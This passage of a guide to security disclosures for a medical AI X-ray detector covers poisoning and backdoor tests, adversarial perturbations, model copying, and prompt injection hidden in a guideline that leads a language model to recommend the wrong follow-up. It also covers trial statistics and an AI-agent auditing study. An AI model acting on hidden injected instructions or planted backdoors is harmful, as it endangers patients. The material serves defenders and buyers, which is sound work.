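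| Poisoning tests | "Our pipeline is secure against data poisoning." | "We planted 250 marked images with wrong labels in a copy of the training data, and our checks found 238. In a separate test with correct labels, they found 41 of 250. After cleaning, the first backdoor worked in 2% of attempts and the second in 64%." | Public; auditors also get the marks |
| Robust accuracy | "The detector is adversarially trained." | "On 1,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without, the detector found 91% of collapses and raised false alarms on 6% of the rest. We then changed each pixel by at most 2/255, using projected gradient descent with 100 steps, ten starting points and full access to the weights. It found 36% and raised false alarms on 43%." | Public |
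| Protection against copying | "Our technology is fully protected." | "Hired testers with an ordinary login sent 5,000 X-rays and built a copy that agreed with the detector on 82% of new images. Of the altered images they prepared on the copy, 29% also misled the detector." | Hospitals and the FDA |
| Privacy budget | "We use differential privacy." | "ε = 3 and δ = one in a million per patient, for fine-tuning only, and at most ε = 15 over five versions. The detector finds 70% of small collapses in women over 70, down from 81%." | Public; auditors also get the training settings |
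| Version identity | "Always up to date." | "This statement covers version 5.0 only. Every result carries the version number, and the release notes give the hash of the weights. We have withdrawn versions 3 and 4." | Public |
| Bought-in models | "Powered by a leading AI model." | "We name the supplier and exact version in the manual. The supplier gives 90 days' notice of changes and does not disclose its training text. In 300 independent trials with instructions hidden in a guideline, no draft omitted a collapse that the detector had flagged, but 21 recommended the wrong follow-up." | Hospitals and the FDA |
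| Time to patch and restore | "We respond promptly to incidents." | "In our last drill, 19 of 20 hospitals restored the previous version within 8 hours, and the last took 30. Last year, half of our fixes for critical software flaws reached hospitals within 21 days, and the slowest took 45." | Hospitals and the FDA |
| Known remaining weaknesses | "No known vulnerabilities." | "Anyone who can alter an X-ray before it reaches the detector can hide most collapses. Our checks miss most poisoned images that have correct labels. A radiologist must read every X-ray." | Public; radiologists also get a warning on screen |

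The last row should follow from the others. If a manufacturer reports in the fourth row that its detector finds 36% of collapses on altered images but lists no known weaknesses in the last, it probably didn't check the two rows against each other. Buyers can spot such contradictions without technical training.

### How to recognise an empty claim

A good test of any claim is to ask what result would have stopped the manufacturer from making it. For example, "We use differential privacy" would be true even at ε = 50, which sets no practical limit, or if the guarantee covered only single images and not whole patients.

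The claim "adversarially trained" means little unless the statement also gives the strength of the attack used in training. The claim could describe a detector trained against pixel changes of 0.25/255, which are smaller than one brightness level and disappear when someone saves the image as an ordinary file. The attack used in testing should be at least as strong as the one used in training.

Security certificates are harder to judge because a genuine one may not cover the model. A certificate under ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, means that an auditor examined how the company handles things like staff access, passwords and backups. The auditor may not have tested the detector on altered X-rays or checked any training labels. Certificates state their scope, often in one sentence, and if the scope is only "hosting and support services", the certificate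 does not cover the model.

Manufacturers can make empty claims by following official advice. In the cybersecurity section of its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA suggests differential privacy and adversarial training but doesn't ask for ε or the strength of the attack. A company that only copies these terms into its manual gives a hospital nothing to check.

Other warning signs are percentages without a denominator, tests without a date or version number, and phrases such as "designed to resist", which describe an intention. "No successful attacks to date" may only mean that nobody has looked for any, and a company that doesn't investigate missed collapses can keep making this claim for years.

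### What 300 clean trials prove

The language-model row reports that no draft omitted a flagged collapse in 300 trials. If the attack really succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is

(1 − p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So if the attack worked at least 1% of the time, all 300 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. Statisticians say that the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. When every attempt fails, the upper limit is approximately 3/n, so 30 trials put the rate below about 10%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. A single success in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

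A rate below 1% may still be too high. If someone hid the instruction in a guideline that the model consulted for 1,000 drafts, and the true rate were 0.9%, about nine drafts would omit a collapse.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers wrote 30 hidden instructions and ran each ten times. If each instruction either always works or never works, the testers learn no more from ten runs than from one. They can truthfully report 300 trials, but they have only 30 independent results and a limit of about 10%. The statement should give both the number of different instructions and the number of runs.

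The testers must also show that their attack can work. If it also fails on a version of the product without the safeguard, the clean result probably reflects a weak attack. If they fix failures and test again, they need to use new instructions, because a fix made for particular instructions will naturally pass a test that repeats them.

Even a perfect result applies only to the attack tested. Of the same 300 drafts, 21 recommended the wrong follow-up, because the safeguard that blocks drafts omitting a collapse doesn't check recommendations. The 1% figure also doesn't cover new kinds of instruction that an attacker might invent.

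Each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so if a manufacturer tests ten attacks, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 50%. To be 95% confident that all ten rates are below 1%, the manufacturer would need about 530 clean trials of each attack.

### How much to publish

Manufacturers have serious reasons for keeping test results to themselves. An attacker can learn from published success rates which product is easiest to attack and which method to use. The poisoning row, for example, shows that images with correct labels usually escape the checks. Details of the network or training method may be worth money to a competitor. Manufacturers that report their results honestly may also lose sales, because a hospital that sees "finds 36% of collapses on altered X-rays" in one brochure and "adversarially trained" in another may well buy the second product, even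 if it would have found only 20% on the same test.

However, secrecy protects weak products as well as strong ones. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's announcement of its guide to purchased AI, *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026), reports that vendors leave risks such as leakage of training data undisclosed and that hospitals struggle to verify the integrity of models. It recommends that hospitals investigate products before buying them and require openness in contracts. A hospital that doesn't know the 36% figure can't see why it should pay for X-ray machines that sign their images, and it may let the detector clear normal scans without a radiologist.

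Secrecy also hinders attackers less than it seems to. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights can measure robust accuracy in an afternoon, while the hospital can't. Researchers have already reported that human reviewers miss most clean-label images, so leaving this out of a statement would mostly keep it from buyers. The argument that publication helps attackers is stronger for information they couldn't work out or look up. Few attacks on medical AI in use are known, so neither side can prove its case from experience.

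A workable rule is for manufacturers to publish information that still helps defenders when attackers know it, and to withhold thresholds that attackers could deliberately stay below.

| Information | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type and strength of each attack, number of trials, results | Public | Hospitals need it to plan, and an attacker with the weights can measure it anyway |
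| Number of training images audited at random | Public | The number doesn't reveal which images the radiologists will read |
| Limit on images per person; alarm levels for unusual queries or flag rates | FDA and auditors | A poisoner who knows that the limit is 100 will send 99 |
| ε, δ, the protected unit and the loss of accuracy | Public | The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows these numbers |
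| Altered images and triggers that worked | Auditors, under contract | They are ready-made attacks |
| Names of hospitals that supplied data | FDA | They tell a poisoner whose archive to target; the public can have each hospital's region and size |
| Network design and training recipe | FDA | Competitors could use them, and buyers can judge the results without them |
| Software flaw that has no fix yet | Hospitals at once, with a workaround; the public when the fix is ready | Early publication helps attackers more than patients |
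| Weakness that the manufacturer doesn't expect to fix | Public | Waiting for a fix would mean never telling anyone |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Security researchers often give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it. If a manufacturer also waits for a repair before disclosing its product's weakness to altered X-rays, it can stay silent indefinitely, because that weakness has no repair date.

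The fairest way to protect honest manufacturers from losing sales would be for every buyer to demand the same numbers. Until then, a company that publishes poor results should explain beside each one what the hospital can do about it, which competitors that don't publish theirs can't offer.

### Checking claims from outside

Unchecked claims can be very far from the truth. National Law Review's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* reports that a US defence contractor gave its own security the highest possible score, 110. A government assessment scored it −170, on a scale that goes down to −203. The company paid $507,144 to settle the allegations. It had no AI product, but the case matters to any hospital that relies on a supplier's answers to a questionnaire.

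The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes signed declarations of this kind among its controls. It also covers tracing where data came from, the ability to audit models, dependence on other companies' components, and what a system does when it fails. Hospitals should ask for evidence on these four topics as well as a declaration.

How much a hospital can check depends on what it has access to. With only the installed product, it can compare the version number and hash with those in the release notes, time how long it takes to restore the previous version, and place harmless test instructions in a guideline to see whether the drafts change. It should run these checks on a separate test installation with invented patients. Some licences forbid such testing, so the purchase contract has to allow it.

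An auditor needs the manufacturer's help to check other claims. Without the weights, the auditor can't measure robust accuracy properly, and without the training data, the auditor can't repeat the planted-poison test. The manufacturer could let the auditor work on the manufacturer's computers, so that no patient's X-ray leaves them. The manufacturer shouldn't know in advance which test images the auditor will use.

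An auditor can disprove a privacy claim by attacking the model, but can't confirm it that way. At ε = 3, an attacker who wrongly identifies 0.1% of people outside the training data as members can correctly identify at most about 2% of the people in it. If an auditor who knows whose data was used identifies 5% at the same false-positive rate, and the sample is large enough to rule out luck, the claim is false. The cause could be a programming error that left some gradients unclipped, which recalculating ε from the settings wouldn't reveal. An attack that identifies fewer than 2% is consistent with the claim, but a better attack might still disprove it.

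An outsider cannot tell from the product whether a technician altered an X-ray before the hospital first hashed it, or how many failed tests the manufacturer left out of its resilience statement. Registering the test plan with an auditor before testing starts would solve the second problem at little cost.

### AI agents as auditors

Few hospitals employ anyone who can carry out these attacks, so it would help if software could do the work. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) tested whether AI agents could. An agent here is a language model that can run commands on a computer and react to the results. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions. It could use at most 40 commands to program four tests, combine the results into one score and save a report.

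The tests measured how well the clinical model withstood altered inputs, how well it resisted membership inference, whether its predicted probabilities matched real outcomes (calibration), and how many small steps it took to move a patient's data far enough to change the answer. Each gives a number from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and the total is

(0.35 × altered inputs + 0.25 × membership + 0.20 × calibration + 0.20 × steps) × 100.

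Eniolade trained three kinds of classifier on each of two patient datasets, one on breast tumours and one on deaths in intensive care. The table gives the reference results that the agents had to match.

| Data and classifier | Altered inputs | Membership | Calibration | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.84 |
| Tumours, random forest | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 71.21 |
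| Tumours, adversarially trained trees | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.41 |
| Intensive care, logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.60 |
| Intensive care, random forest | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 59.60 |
| Intensive care, adversarially trained trees | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.71 |

Three language models each audited all six classifiers three times, for 54 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each got full marks in all 18 runs, which required a total within 5 points of the reference and every component within 0.10. GPT-4o got full marks in 11 of 18. In five of its failed runs it stopped without writing a report, and in another it saved an empty file. In the seventh, it got all four components right but combined them wrongly, reporting 34.84 instead of 56.84.

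That last failure matters most for a hospital, because a wrong total in a tidy report is harder to notice than an empty file. Eniolade could catch the error only by knowing the right answer. A hospital could afford to repeat the audit several times and compare the totals, since all 54 runs together cost about $47.

The perfect scores also need caution, because 18 successes out of 18 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%, by the same calculation as for the 300 trials. More importantly, the instructions described each attack step by step, so the experiment shows that these agents can carry out a known procedure, not that they could find a weakness nobody had described to them. The procedure left out poisoning and copying, and the classifiers were much simpler than an X-ray detector. The agents also had the model file and the training data, which manufacturers seldom give customers.

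The score is a weak point. Eniolade took its weights and cut-offs from his own earlier paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed. He calls a total of 80 or more suitable for "production". The altered-inputs component is 1 minus the fall in AUROC, so a model that an attack reduces from perfect to guessing (an AUROC of 1.0 to 0.5) still gets 0.5. The paper describes this result as near 0. With full marks on the other three tests, the model's total would be 82.5, so a hospital that looked only at the total would approve a model that an attacker could make useless.

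Even a perfect component score can be misleading. The agents estimated the harmful changes on a simpler stand-in model, as an attacker without access to the weights would. Eniolade points out that the test can't show whether the adversarially trained trees scored 1.000 because their training worked or because the stand-in pointed the attack in the wrong direction. Agents could make routine audits much cheaper, but someone who understands the tests still has to decide which ones to run and interpret the results.

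### What an overclaim can cost

In the United States, a false statement about security can lead to a fraud case even if nobody has attacked the product. The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly submits false claims for federal money. Employees and others can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, settled a False Claims Act case on 31 July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that between February 2016 and September 2023 the company sold federal agencies sequencing systems with security vulnerabilities, without an adequate programme to find and fix them. The government also alleged that Illumina falsely claimed its software met cybersecurity standards,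 including those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* sets Illumina's payment at $9.8 million plus interest at 4.33% from 6 March 2025. The $9.8 million includes $4.3 million in restitution and is about 2.3 times that amount. The government contended that the claims for payment were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". Illumina denied the allegations, and no court decided whether they were true. The agreement doesn't release the company from criminal liability or from claims for personal injury.

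Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, brought the lawsuit and received $1.9 million. Her complaint alleged that ordinary users had privileges to view and change confidential patient data, that programmers had written login credentials into the software, and that managers suppressed employees' warnings. *DOJ Settlement With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk* (Dunn, Florence and colleagues, 2025) describes the settlement as apparently the first of its kind with a medical device maker.

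Lawyers disagree about how far the case reaches. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) says the lawsuit was based on the FDA's cybersecurity requirements and makes it possible to enforce them through this law. Dunn and colleagues note that the government didn't cite any FDA requirement as the reason the claims were false, and the text of the agreement supports them. The agreement also covers only systems that federal agencies bought. Lenore had argued that laboratories' bills to federal health programmes for tests run on the machines were also false, but the agreement doesn't adopt that theory. For the collapsed-lung product, a sale to a Veterans Affairs hospital would clearly carry the risk of a lawsuit under this law, while a sale to a private hospital might not.

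Illumina's case is one of a growing number. Mayer Brown counts nine cybersecurity settlements totalling more than $52 million in fiscal year 2025, and quotes a Justice Department official who said that such cases are "not about data breaches" but "premised on misrepresentations". Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counts 17 settlements since 2021, 11 of them started by whistleblowers. The largest settlement, with a defence contractor, also began with a former employee, a security director who said the company had ignored his warnings.

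The Illumina case gives little support for publishing as few numbers as possible, as a cautious lawyer might advise. The alleged falsehood was a general assurance about standards, the kind companies use because it seems safe. The government also objected to missing security work, which publishing less would not have fixed. A statement such as "36% on altered images, in this test, on version 5.0" is hard to call false if the manufacturer kept the test record.

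The law also covers reckless disregard for the truth, according to Mayer Brown, so whoever signs the statement should see the test records first. The firm adds that contractors run a risk when they fail to correct a claim that has become inaccurate. If the supplier replaces the language model in the collapsed-lung product, the manufacturer should withdraw the claim of no omissions in 300 trials until it repeats the test.

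### What a buyer should ask first

A hospital may get only one short exchange with a manufacturer before it has to decide, so the questions below start with those whose answers most affect how staff should use the product.

1. **Which weaknesses remain, and what do we have to do about each?** An answer of "none" is a reason to look harder at everything else.
2. **Which attacks did you test on the exact version we would install, how strong were they, and how many attempts succeeded?** Ask for the attacks that the manufacturer left out as well.
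3. **How quickly can we return to an earlier version, and when did you last practise it with a hospital?** This helps against any bad update, whether an attacker or a mistake caused it.
4. **Do you retrain on customers' data, and how much deliberately planted poison did your checks find?** If the manufacturer never retrains, the hospital can move on to the next question.
5. **Which models did you buy from other companies, and can the supplier change them without telling you?** According to Healthcare Innovation's *New Comprehensive AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide for Healthcare*, hospitals often have limited visibility into components that reach them through several layers of suppliers.
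6. **May we, or an auditor we choose, test the product and publish the results?** A refusal to allow publication is more understandable than a refusal to allow testing.
7. **What are ε and δ, and do they protect a patient or an image?** This moves near the top for a model trained only on cancer patients.

Company certificates aren't on the list because manufacturers usually offer them unasked. The hospital should put the answers it relies on into the contract and require the manufacturer to update them for every new version.
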